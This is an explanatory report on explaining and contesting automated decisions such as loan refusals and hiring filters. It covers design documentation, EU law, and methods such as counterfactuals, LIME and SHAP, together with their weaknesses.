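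Even a short, fair model can do harm if officials feel unable to disagree with it. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, based on a case study of COMPAS, describes a judge who receives a high risk score. She can point to the science if she follows the score and is wrong, but she takes the blame if she departs from it and the defendant reoffends. An explanation such as "prior arrests" makes the trap worse, because it gives her a respectable reason to follow a score whose basis remains uncertain. The paper calls this "accountability washing" and treats readable models as necessary but not sufficient. Defendants also need an effective right to contest the score, and judges need the power to reject it.

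The incentive is plausible, but the case study develops a concept and does not measure how often judges give in to it. A points card would not remove the incentive, since a judge who departs from the total would still have to explain why. But she could at least name the row she disagreed with, such as one that counted an arrest that ended in an acquittal.

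## Stating and recording what a system is for

Ana can see from a points card how many points she loses for each missed payment, but not what the bank counts as a default or why it set the cutoff at 0. People at the bank made those choices, and the bank could publish them even if its model were a neural network that nobody can understand.

### Design publicity

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, want organisations to publish four things:

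- what they want the system to achieve, and which values limit it, such as privacy or equal treatment
- how they turned that goal into something a computer can measure
- how well the system performs, and how they tested it
- proof that they apply the same system to everyone

Their main example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. If the vendor trains the system simply to be right as often as possible, its training counts letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away a fan. Once the vendor publishes this, security experts can object that letting in a terrorist is far more serious. The three authors want people to be able to argue about the published reasons, and do not expect those reasons to persuade everyone.

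A counterfactual explanation gives Ana less to argue with, because it takes for granted that missed payments should count.

### The choices at Ana's bank

The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it has to define repayment. Loi and colleagues describe the same problem at an airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose. If the airline defines a lost customer as one who brings in no revenue for a year, it counts people who flew on free tickets as lost, unless the definition also requires that the customer took no flights.

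EU banking rules generally treat a borrower as in default once a payment is more than 90 days late, but a bank could train its model to predict any payment more than 30 days late. The bank's definition would then count a borrower who pays six weeks late and repays everything with interest as a failure, even though the EU rules generally would not treat that borrower as in default. Ana, who has missed two payments, might well be such a borrower.

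The cut-off involves another choice. Suppose the bank gains *g* when a borrower repays and loses *L* when one defaults. If *p* is the chance of repayment, lending is profitable on average when

p × g > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (g + L)

Ana's bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is below 50%, which maximises profit only if a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. If a repaid loan earns €1,000 and a default costs €4,000, the bank breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, or a score of about 1.4. If it still lends at 50%, it must have another aim, such as reaching people whom other banks refuse. Publishing the figures would let people debate that aim, although some might want a stricter cut-off, which would not help Ana.

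The bank would also have to say what it means by fairness. It could approve the same share of men as women, or it could refuse the same share of men as women among those who would have repaid, but often it cannot do both. Its evidence is also incomplete, because it knows whether the people it accepted repaid, but not how many of those it refused would have.

Loi and colleagues conclude that if a system's goals are justified, it achieves them well enough and the organisation applies it consistently, then every resulting decision is just, including the refusal of a loan to someone who would have repaid it. They borrow the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that the outcomes of just institutions are just. This is persuasive for errors that nobody could have avoided, because no lender can predict perfectly. It does not cover mistakes about the past, such as a missed payment that the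 bank recorded in the wrong file. The emphasis on consistency is also in tension with the GDPR's right to human intervention, which is useful only if the human may sometimes depart from the model.

### Writing the requirements first

Software developers usually write down what a system must do before they build it, so that testers can check whether it does. Two small studies suggest that this is hard for explanations.

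In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues describe a ten-week experiment from 2023. A sociology student drafted rules on explaining AI systems, and a computer science student tried to comply with them, using models that predicted outcomes such as sepsis and loan default. Each had a professor and a doctoral student as advisers. Over seven weekly rounds, the computer science student often looked for loopholes by writing deliberately poor explanations that still met the rules.

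The first drafts were vague. One required a plain-language statement of a tool's "general functional nature", and the engineers did not know what to say beyond the fact that it used AI. A later draft limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, which was too little space to explain a tool adequately. By the seventh week, the draft specified who needed an explanation, including people affected by a decision who never use the tool, and required examples of when users should not rely on the tool alone. The team concluded that only tests with people can show whether readers understand an explanation, but the seventh draft did not require such tests. The experiment involved one pair of students and no real users, so it shows only that workable rules are possible, not that companies would follow them.

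*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026) studied eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck. Their example was a real driver-assistance system that monitors the side of a truck. The practitioners worked in groups, thinking aloud, and tried three standard techniques for each of three tasks: gathering requirements for explanations, writing them down and checking them.

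They did not agree on what an explanation was. Discussion drifted towards performance and safety, and many of the requirements they wrote were too vague to test. When checking the requirements, they often debated the wording instead of asking whether an explanation would help anyone understand the system. These are early results from one company, but they fit the experience of the students, whose drafts improved once they decided who an explanation was for and what would count as proof that it worked.

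Ana's bank could write a requirement that meets both conditions: "After reading the refusal letter, at least 45 of 50 test applicants can name the item that counted most against them." This test is useful because the bank could fail it. The bank would also learn, before training a neural network, that it needs a reliable way to rank the items.

### What the law makes firms write down

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their processing from the time they choose how to do it. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, links this duty to the right to an explanation, so controllers would have to plan for explanations from the start. This reading is reasonable because transparency is one of the principles Article 25 protects. But Article 25 does not mention explanations, and it lets controllers consider cost. It also binds Marta's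 employer, not the vendor that designed the hiring filter.

The GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before starting high-risk processing. The assessment must describe the purpose of the processing, whether it is necessary and what risks it poses to people. Article 27 of the AI Act also requires public bodies and lenders to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. This second requirement therefore covers Ana's bank, but generally not a private employer like Marta's.

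Developers also use voluntary formats. A datasheet records where a dataset came from and what it leaves out. Nahar and colleagues describe a model card as a record of a model's purpose, training data and results for different groups of people. A card for Marta's filter might show that it passes 30% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women, so an employer would see the gap before the filter rejected anyone.

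The AI Act will make much of this compulsory for high-risk systems, from December 2027 in lending and recruitment. Three articles matter most here:

- Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before it puts the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose, its general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what it optimises for, and how the provider tested it. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*.
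- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it.

Annex IV comes close to the first three parts of design publicity, except that the provider does not have to publish the result. Article 13 is much looser. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) analysed a draft of the Act in *Reclaiming transparency* and found that a provider could read the transparency duty in several ways, for example as a duty only to tell deployers how to interpret the output, or as a duty to reveal how the system reaches it. The final wording allows the same readings. Marta's vendor could argue that a note saying "scores below 60 indicate a weak match" is enough,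 but a recruiter who knows only that could hardly exercise the oversight that Article 14 requires.

Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, sees a wider problem with rules of this kind because they let software designers decide what the law means. If a rule requires a system to be accurate, one designer may build the most accurate system possible, while another may choose one that is accurate enough and easier to understand. The designer's interpretation then applies for as long as the software runs, sometimes for decades. Documentation cannot prevent this, but it can show later readers that the designer made a choice.

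### General-purpose models

A chatbot has no single goal like predicting repayment, so some developers publish a specification of how they want it to behave. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. These documents cover topics such as whose instructions take priority and what the model should refuse. If a chatbot refused to help Ana write a complaint to her bank, she could check the document to see whether the developer intended that. But she could not assume that the model follows the document. OpenAI wrote in a 2025 version of the Model Spec that its released models did not yet fully reflect it.

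EU law also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. The list reproduced by Mishcon de Reya includes the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, the number of parameters, and the key design choices with the reasons for them. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, provides a standard form for this documentation. Developers give part of the information to companies that build on their models, and the rest to authorities on request. For the most powerful models, signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on which principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions.

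### Sealing the rule in advance

A published rule does little good if the organisation secretly applies a different one. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a way to detect this while the rule itself stays secret. It relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. At Ana's bank, it would work like this:

1. Before it takes applications, the bank computes a short code from its model and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the bank cannot later produce a different model that matches it.
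2. When the bank decides on Ana's application, it publishes similar codes for her data and for the result.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which is a calculation that lets anyone confirm that the sealed model, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed result. The proof reveals none of the three.
4. If Ana sues, a court can order the bank to hand over the model and her data, and can check that they match the codes.

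This provides the proof of consistency that Loi and colleagues ask for. It would also help Marta, because a vendor that had committed to the version that rejected her could not present an updated version as that one. The vendor could still destroy the old file, but a court might then assume that its contents would have hurt the vendor's case.

A proof can also show that a rule has a certain property, for example that changing an applicant's sex would not change the score. Marta's filter could pass that test and still mark her down for the career gap. Kroll and colleagues warn that showing software matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or fair. A proof would not reveal a false entry in Ana's file either, since it only confirms what the model did with the data it received.

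The amount of computation required limits the method's use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a lender could prove to an auditor that its credit scores came from an approved neural network. *ZK-SR117* (2026) applies similar proofs to fair-lending statistics from 409,905 US mortgage records, but with a four-feature formula much like Ana's. For the largest AI models, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), the proofs still need orders of magnitude too much computation for commercial use. The method is therefore most practical for small models, which a bank could publish instead if it were willing to give up secrecy.

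### What designers intended and what the model learned

Design documents record what people wanted, but training may produce something else. Marta's vendor could truthfully write that its filter looks for good accountants and never uses an applicant's sex, and still sell a filter that penalises career gaps. Loi and colleagues note that even a credit system built to the most advanced standards of equal treatment may not be impartial in practice, so they also want test results.

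Test results answer part of the objection because they describe the trained model itself, but they cover only what someone thought to measure. Results by sex might show that Marta's filter disadvantages women without showing that career gaps are the reason. Someone has to probe the model to find that out. Ganapini (2021) makes a similar point in *Transparency as design publicity*, a summary of Loi and colleagues' paper, and would keep post hoc explanations as a way to check what might have gone wrong.

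### Who gets to read the documents

Much of this material never reaches the people it concerns.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | Authorities, in confidence |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployers, and the public through an EU database, with exceptions for policing and migration |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, lenders and some others | Authorities receive the results; the public sees a summary if a public authority wrote it |
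| General-purpose model documentation | Developer | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model see part of it |

Busuioc and colleagues distinguish between disclosure, which lets outsiders see the original material, and communication, in which the organisation under scrutiny decides what to tell them. They argue that the draft Act mostly offered communication, because most providers could assess their own compliance and authorities had to keep any documents they obtained confidential. Journalists and campaigners, who often discover problems first, would have little original material to examine. The final Act answers some of their criticisms by letting people complain to the authorities and giving them a right to an explanation in Article 86, but it keeps the confidentiality rules.

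*Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* would limit full transparency to oversight bodies because of concerns about privacy, gaming and trade secrets. Privacy and gaming are reasons to withhold the data and the model, but they give little reason to withhold the choices behind them. A bank can publish its definition of default without exposing anyone's personal information, and applicants cannot game its estimate of what a default costs. A lender might still call its cut-off a trade secret, but that is a much narrower claim than secrecy for the whole file.

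Buyers could also insist on openness. Busuioc and colleagues cite the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries knew little about algorithms they had outsourced and referred the auditors' questions to the suppliers. They suggest that public authorities require vendors to give up secrecy as a condition of sale. A government has the buying power to do this and often has a duty to justify its decisions. Marta's employer has less reason to press its vendor, because much of the harm from a bad filter falls on the applicants.

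## Explaining a single decision after the model is built

Design documents describe how a bank treats applicants in general, but Ana wants to know why it refused her. If the bank uses the neural network, its staff can use a post hoc method. The best-known are counterfactual explanations, LIME and SHAP, which all run the finished model on altered inputs and build an explanation from the results. They also work on Ana's four-number formula, so she can compare each explanation with what the formula did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what the system actually did and is not merely plausible.

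### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

Ana's counterfactuals are €3,750 more income, €5,000 less debt or one fewer missed payment. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give people statements like these after every automated decision, favourable or not. They argued that these would help a person understand a decision, challenge it or do better next time, without the company having to reveal its model.

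Simple algebra is enough to find these changes in a formula. For a neural network, a program searches for the altered applicant x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Ana's real record, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record, and y′ is the output she wants, such as a score of 0. The first term is large if f(x′) is far from y′, and the second measures how far the altered record is from the real one. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

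The distance d has to put euros and missed payments on one scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the median absolute deviation, the distance of a typical applicant from the middle value for that item, and then add up the results. Suppose this deviation is €10,000 for income, €10,000 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments. The extra income then counts as 0.375, the lower debt as 0.5, and one fewer missed payment as 2. The program would show Ana the income change because it is the smallest. If incomes varied less, with a deviation of €5,000, the extra income would count as 0.75 and the program would show her the debt change instead. In both cases it would leave out the missed payments, although they lowered her score the most.

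A poor choice of distance can produce nonsensical results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race. They then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they did not adjust the distance for scale, one student's result was an earlier grade average of −1.6. When they used the scaled distance and limited race to the two recorded values, the results made sense. Three white students would have needed a different exam score, while two Black students would also have needed to be white, which showed that the model used race.

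Race did not appear in the white students' explanations, although the same model used it. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a factor may have mattered even if it is absent from a counterfactual, and they recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

The method also treats each item as independent of the others. They defend this assumption for checking a file, since a clerk can get one entry wrong and the rest right. It suits planning less well, because Ana might have to borrow money for a course before she could earn more.

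### LIME: a simple formula that fits near one person

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It imitates a complex model, but only around one case. For Ana, it would work like this:

1. The program invents thousands of applicants by randomly changing her details.
2. It runs the network on each of them and records the scores.
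3. It gives more weight to invented applicants who resemble Ana.
4. It finds the short formula that best reproduces the network's scores, with errors near Ana counting most.

For a text such as Marta's CV, the program deletes words at random instead. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g with the lowest value of

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

f(z) is the network's score for an invented applicant z, and g(z) is the simple formula's score. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is z's distance from Ana and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the formula short. The numbers in the resulting formula are the explanation.

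If the bank ran LIME on Ana's own formula, it would get the same formula back. A network might instead take off 1.6 points for the first missed payment, 0.4 for the second and nothing for any others, so that Ana still loses 2.0. If LIME gives equal weight to invented applicants with one, two or three missed payments and ignores the rest, its estimate is 0.2 points lost per missed payment. If it also includes those with none and with four, the estimate is 0.44. Each figure comes from the best straight-line fit over its range, but neither shows that Ana's first missed payment took off 1.6 points. The person who runs the program sets the range by choosing σ.

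Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no simple formula that matches the model faithfully if the model is very irregular near the case. They suggested that the program estimate how well the formula fits and show the user the result. They thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to random variation in the sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. If the bank ran LIME twice on Ana's refusal, it might get two different explanations.

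LIME can still help people find faults in their own models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether online messages were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of the messages held back for testing correctly, and that figure alone would not have revealed a fault. LIME showed that the classifier relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", because 99% of the training messages containing that word were about atheism.

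### SHAP: dividing up the difference from an average

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP uses the rule to calculate how much Ana's income, debt and missed payments each contribute to the gap between her score and the average score.

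The calculation begins with the average score of a comparison group, as if the bank knew nothing about Ana. It then reveals her details one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. The order can affect the size of these changes, so SHAP averages them over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of item i, and n is the number of items. S is a set of items that the calculation has already revealed, |S| is the number of items in it, and v(S) is the expected score when the bank knows only those items. The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the items in S come before i.

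For a formula like Ana's, if the items are independent of one another, this simplifies to

contribution = weight × (Ana's value − average value)

Suppose the average applicant earns €35,000, owes €15,000 and has missed 0.5 payments, which gives an average score of 1.9. Ana's income contributes 0.8 × (3 − 3.5) = −0.4, her debt −0.6 × (2 − 1.5) = −0.3, and her missed payments −1.0 × (2 − 0.5) = −1.5. Adding these to 1.9 gives her score of −0.3.

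Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of dividing the score meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing item must get nothing, and an item's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the item matters more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. But the proof assumes the comparison group has already been chosen. SHAP is also slow to compute exactly, because 20 items have more than a million combinations. The software therefore often approximates.

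### The same refusal with a different comparison group

Suppose the bank instead compares Ana with applicants who earn €25,000, owe €20,000 and have missed 1.5 payments on average.

| | All applicants | Applicants with weaker finances |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Ana's income | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Ana's debt | −0.3 | 0 |
| Ana's missed payments | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ana's score | −0.3 | −0.3 |

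Her income now counts in her favour and her debt no longer matters, although the model, her record and the refusal are the same. Both columns are correct. The first explains why she scored well below the typical applicant, and the second explains why she scored slightly below people with weaker finances. If the bank told her only that her income had contributed +0.4, she could not interpret that figure without knowing the comparison group.

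This choice can also hide discrimination. If Marta's vendor compares her only with other applicants who have a two-year career gap, SHAP gives her gap a contribution of exactly 0, however heavily the filter penalises gaps. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) constructs a similar case with two population groups. Comparing a person with her own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the influence from one feature to the other.

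A regulator could prescribe the comparison group, such as everyone who applied to the bank in the past year, but the bank would still make several other choices.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial contexts. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the explanation to reveal them. A bank that has refused Ana and expects her to complain would rather give her an explanation she cannot dispute. It can often find one without lying, because it chooses the model, the explanation method, the settings and the comparison group.

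They tested how much these choices matter:

- They applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave the first of 12 features a strong influence, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the ninth the most.
- On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.
- Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes patients. SHAP still gave different explanations for a patient about whom the models agreed.

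The last result is especially problematic because different models can be equally good (model multiplicity), so a bank could choose among them partly by how their explanations look.

A model's owner can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Bordt and colleagues point out that many explanation methods run the model on unrealistic inputs, and that the owner can change the outputs for those inputs without changing any real decision. Marta's vendor could program its filter to recognise the garbled CVs that LIME produces by deleting words, and to ignore career gaps only in those. LIME's explanation would then show that gaps do not matter. An examiner who could read the code might discover this trick, but would find it much harder to object to an ordinary choice between two good models.

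They conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator who suspects a pattern of discrimination, but it doesn't help Ana much, because she can't run the model and needs to know which entry in her own file to check.

Their criticism also applies less to counterfactuals than to the other two methods. A bank can pick the counterfactual that suits it, but an examiner can test it by entering €3,750 more income and seeing whether the refusal becomes an approval. Nobody can check a contribution of +0.4 this way unless the bank also discloses its method, settings and comparison group.

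It is also unclear who is responsible for a bad choice of explanation method. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) ask whether a provider has failed in its duty of care if it chooses an unsuitable explanation tool for an AI system that itself works properly.

### When SHAP gives credit to the wrong item

SHAP can mislead even when everyone is honest and agrees on the comparison group. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with only two yes-or-no items. As a loan model, it might give these scores:

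| | Owns a home | Does not own a home |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| Has no guarantor | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Take an applicant who has a guarantor and owns a home. Her score is 1, and it would be 1 without the home, so the guarantor alone settles it. But if the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 0.75, and SHAP proceeds as follows:

- If it reveals the guarantor first, the expected score rises from 0.75 to 1, and the home then changes nothing.
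- If it reveals the home first, the expected score rises from 0.75 to 1.25, and the guarantor then lowers it to 1.

The guarantor's two effects, +0.25 and −0.25, average to 0, and the home's, 0 and +0.5, average to +0.25. The applicant would conclude that only her home had affected her score, when it had made no difference. The example is artificial, but Létoffé and colleagues found the same problem in models whose outputs vary smoothly.

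They propose a corrected score that keeps Shapley's averaging but replaces the expected score v(S) with a yes-or-no test. The value is 1 if the items in S guarantee the result whatever the other items are, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the guarantor then gets 1 and the home gets 0.

The correction is less helpful for Ana. No two of her items guarantee a refusal, because a good enough value for the third would always get her approved. With no debt, for example, she would have scored 0.9. Only all three items together guarantee the refusal, so each gets a score of one third. That is right by the corrected method's own standard, but it hides that her missed payments counted against her far more than her debt did. The corrected score is good at identifying items that played no part, but ordinary SHAP gives Ana more information about how much each item mattered.

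Létoffé and colleagues also compared SHAP with nuSHAP, their own program for estimating corrected scores, on 11 datasets. They report "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' rankings of the most important features, but the average overlap (where 1 means perfect agreement) ranged from 0 for handwritten-digit images to 0.84 for a small dataset on iris flowers. They want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many studies that rely on SHAP. Low overlap is a reason to check those studies, but it doesn't show which program was right.

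### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

A bank that has to explain its decisions still needs to choose a method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten of them ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). They first decided which properties each article of the Act requires. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, these were:

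- faithfulness, meaning that the explanation names the features that influenced the output and leaves out only irrelevant ones
- robustness, meaning that it stays much the same for similar cases and, as a partial requirement, resists manipulation
- brevity

They then gave each method between one and five points for each property. ChatGPT drafted the first scores, and the three authors revised them against the research literature and ended up changing every one. A formula turned the points into a result between 0 and 1, counting partial requirements at half weight. Their points produce these results for SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals at once:

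| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranked first of the ten. LIME scored one out of five for stability because its random sampling makes its explanations vary. DiCE also scored one because it can produce different counterfactuals each time it runs.

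Sovrano and colleagues say their scores are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and do not prove that any of them complies with the Act. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2. This supports their choice of weights but does not test the points, which are expert judgements.

Two of SHAP's ratings look generous. It got four out of five for stability, but that rating assumes a fixed model and input and ignores the comparison group, even though changing that group reversed the effect of Ana's income. It also got full marks for naming the right features, which is hard to reconcile with the guarantor example. The ranking gives the bank a better reason to avoid LIME than to trust SHAP.

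The properties are also an interpretation of the law, since Article 86 does not mention stability. The ten methods explain only the model, so none would reveal a loan officer's worry about Ana's short time in her job, even though Article 86 would require the bank to mention it.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

Lawyers were less impressed than one might expect from the scores. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to act as legal advisers to a fictional bank that used an opaque model to refuse loans, and to judge explanations of its refusals. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The explanations came from SHAP, DiCE and LORE, a program that gives one if-then rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite one.

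The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One who struggled with the charts said, "But I am a lawyer." They liked SHAP's chart of the whole model least, because it contained nothing about the individual customer. DiCE did better. A small majority thought a customer could use it to contest a decision, but most did not think it would show whether the decision was lawful and fair. One participant thought it would make customers happy by telling them how to improve their chances, but could not see how it would help anyone detect discrimination.

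State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts gave their answers before the Court of Justice suggested, in CK's case, that a counterfactual could be enough. They were also few and mostly academics. The researchers had told them to assume that the bank was truthful, so the study shows how lawyers react to honest explanations, which is the most favourable case for these methods.

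Some of the complaints are easy to fix. The experts wanted plain text alongside the charts, and information about the whole model as well as the individual case. Ana's bank could write: "Compared with all our applicants last year, your two missed payments lowered your score most. With one fewer, we would have approved the loan." Both sentences accurately describe the formula, and Ana could check the missed payments against her own records.

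Other experts wanted a justification as well. Post hoc methods such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can't provide one, because they only describe how the model responds to its inputs. The bank's staff would have to explain why two missed payments should be enough to refuse someone with a steady income.

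## Whether an explanation lets a person contest a decision

If Ana accepts the bank's refusal, she needs to know how to change her circumstances to get a loan next year. The possibility of getting a different decision this way is called recourse. But if she thinks the bank made a mistake, she wants to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed now, without having to change anything about her life, which is possible only if the decision is contestable.

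The counterfactual "with €3,750 more income, we would have approved you" helps with recourse, but it doesn't address whether the refusal was justified. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that planning and challenging require different facts. Ana's plan has to concern things she can change, such as her debt, while a challenge often concerns things she cannot change and the bank should not have counted, such as her ethnicity.

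How much evidence a person needs to contest a decision depends on whether they want it reviewed or overturned. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review, because it shows a serious possibility of error, from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they use the lower standard. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) defines contestability more broadly, as any mechanism that lets people dispute, review and revise automated outcomes.

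### Wrong about the person or wrong given the data

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) use the higher standard and ask what evidence should make a bank reverse a loan refusal. They judge the bank by its own aims, which are to lend to people who will repay and refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is too low.

If 60 out of 100 people with exactly Ana's income, debt and missed payments would repay, her chance of repaying given those facts is 60%. The refusal was then wrong given the data, because the bank should have approved her under its own 50% cut-off. If only 43 would repay, the refusal was right given the data, but it was still wrong about Ana if she would have repaid.

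The outcome y is 1 if Ana would repay and 0 if she would not. We write x for her true details, p(x) for the share of people with those details who would repay, and τ for the cut-off.

- A decision that is right about the person approves her if y = 1.
- A decision that is right given the data approves her if p(x) > τ.
- The bank actually approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its model's estimate and x̃ is the record it holds.

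The bank could have been wrong to refuse Ana a loan because its model misjudges people like her, its record of her is false, or her income, debt and missed payments leave out something important. Nobody can check whether she would have repaid (y), because she never got the loan.

Holding the bank to its own aims is practical, because most such disputes end in negotiation rather than in court. But it doesn't help Ana challenge the aims themselves, for example by arguing that the cut-off is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people may also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds aside.

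### What intuition adds to an explanation

An explanation describes what a model did, but Ana still has to work out whether the model was wrong. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually do this by intuition, without noticing. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can follow, from nonintuitive models, whose rules nobody can see a reason for. Suppose the bank's points card took off two points for applying after midnight. Ana could understand that rule and still have no idea whether night-time applicants repay less often. Intuition helps people spot obviously bad rules, but it is little help in judging patterns that nobody would have guessed, and organisations value machine learning partly because it finds such patterns that are true.

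Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even correct intuitions help Ana only a little. They consider three kinds of explanation, each of which can conflict with a common rule of thumb. One is an Anchor, an if-then rule. Among people similar to the applicant, those who meet the rule's conditions almost always get the same decision from the model.

| Explanation | Rule of thumb | What a conflict proves |
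|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | A decision about someone nearby is wrong |
| LIME | A factor should push the estimate in a certain direction | An estimate for someone nearby is wrong |
| Anchor | Certain facts are reason enough for a decision | A decision about someone nearby is wrong |

"Someone nearby" may or may not be the applicant herself. On a German credit dataset, one of their models refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. If the two requests deserve the same answer, one of the model's answers is wrong, but the wrong one could be the approval.

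They show this with an artificial model that has one feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true chance of repayment equals x, but the model estimates it as 2x up to 0.5 and as 2 − 2x above that. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 40%, and the model correctly refuses her because her true chance is 20%. An applicant just above 0.25 gets an estimate just over 50% and a loan that should have been refused. The counterfactual therefore reveals a real mistake, but one that benefits the second applicant.

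A conflict with an Anchor has the same weakness. In another model, the Anchor was a rule that a loan term of over 31.5 months, together with certain current-account entries, leads to refusal. The rule covered 83 people in the training data, and the model refused all of them. Someone might reasonably believe that certain savings are enough to justify such long loans. Ten of the 83 had those savings. If that belief is right, the model was wrong about those ten, but not necessarily about the applicant who received the explanation.

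LIME proves even less. For an applicant with an x of 0.6 in the artificial model, it would correctly show that a higher x lowers the model's estimate, although a higher x should raise it. But the model rightly approves everyone within 0.1 of her, so the faulty estimates there don't change any decisions.

The model that approved the larger loan and refused the smaller one was a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues had deliberately let grow without limit. It classified 68% of applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%, so no sensible bank would use it. The proofs, which do not depend on that example, show that these explanations cannot oblige a bank to reverse a decision, since nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere. But the explanations may still meet Huang and Grote's lower standard, because a bank that learns its model would approve a loan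 of 1,382 but refuse one of 1,344 has good reason to look at the application again.

### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence, one for each way the bank can go wrong.

*Models that disagree.* Many models can fit the bank's data equally well. Suppose the bank trains ten of them and three would approve Ana. Only one answer can be right given her data. If it is refusal, three models are wrong about her, and if it is approval, seven are. At least 30% are wrong either way. In general,

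P(wrong) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

and the ten models give an estimate of min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3 for this lower bound.

The theorem assumes that Ana's record is correct. It also assumes that all the models come from the same selection process, with the same data and minimum performance, and differ only in choices such as their settings and random starting points. The bank's own model has to be a random draw from that process, so the bank must have no good reason to think it better than the others. Small samples make the estimate too low on average, but a single sample can make it too high. If only 15% of all such models would approve Ana, a sample of ten would contain three or more that approve her about 18% of the time.

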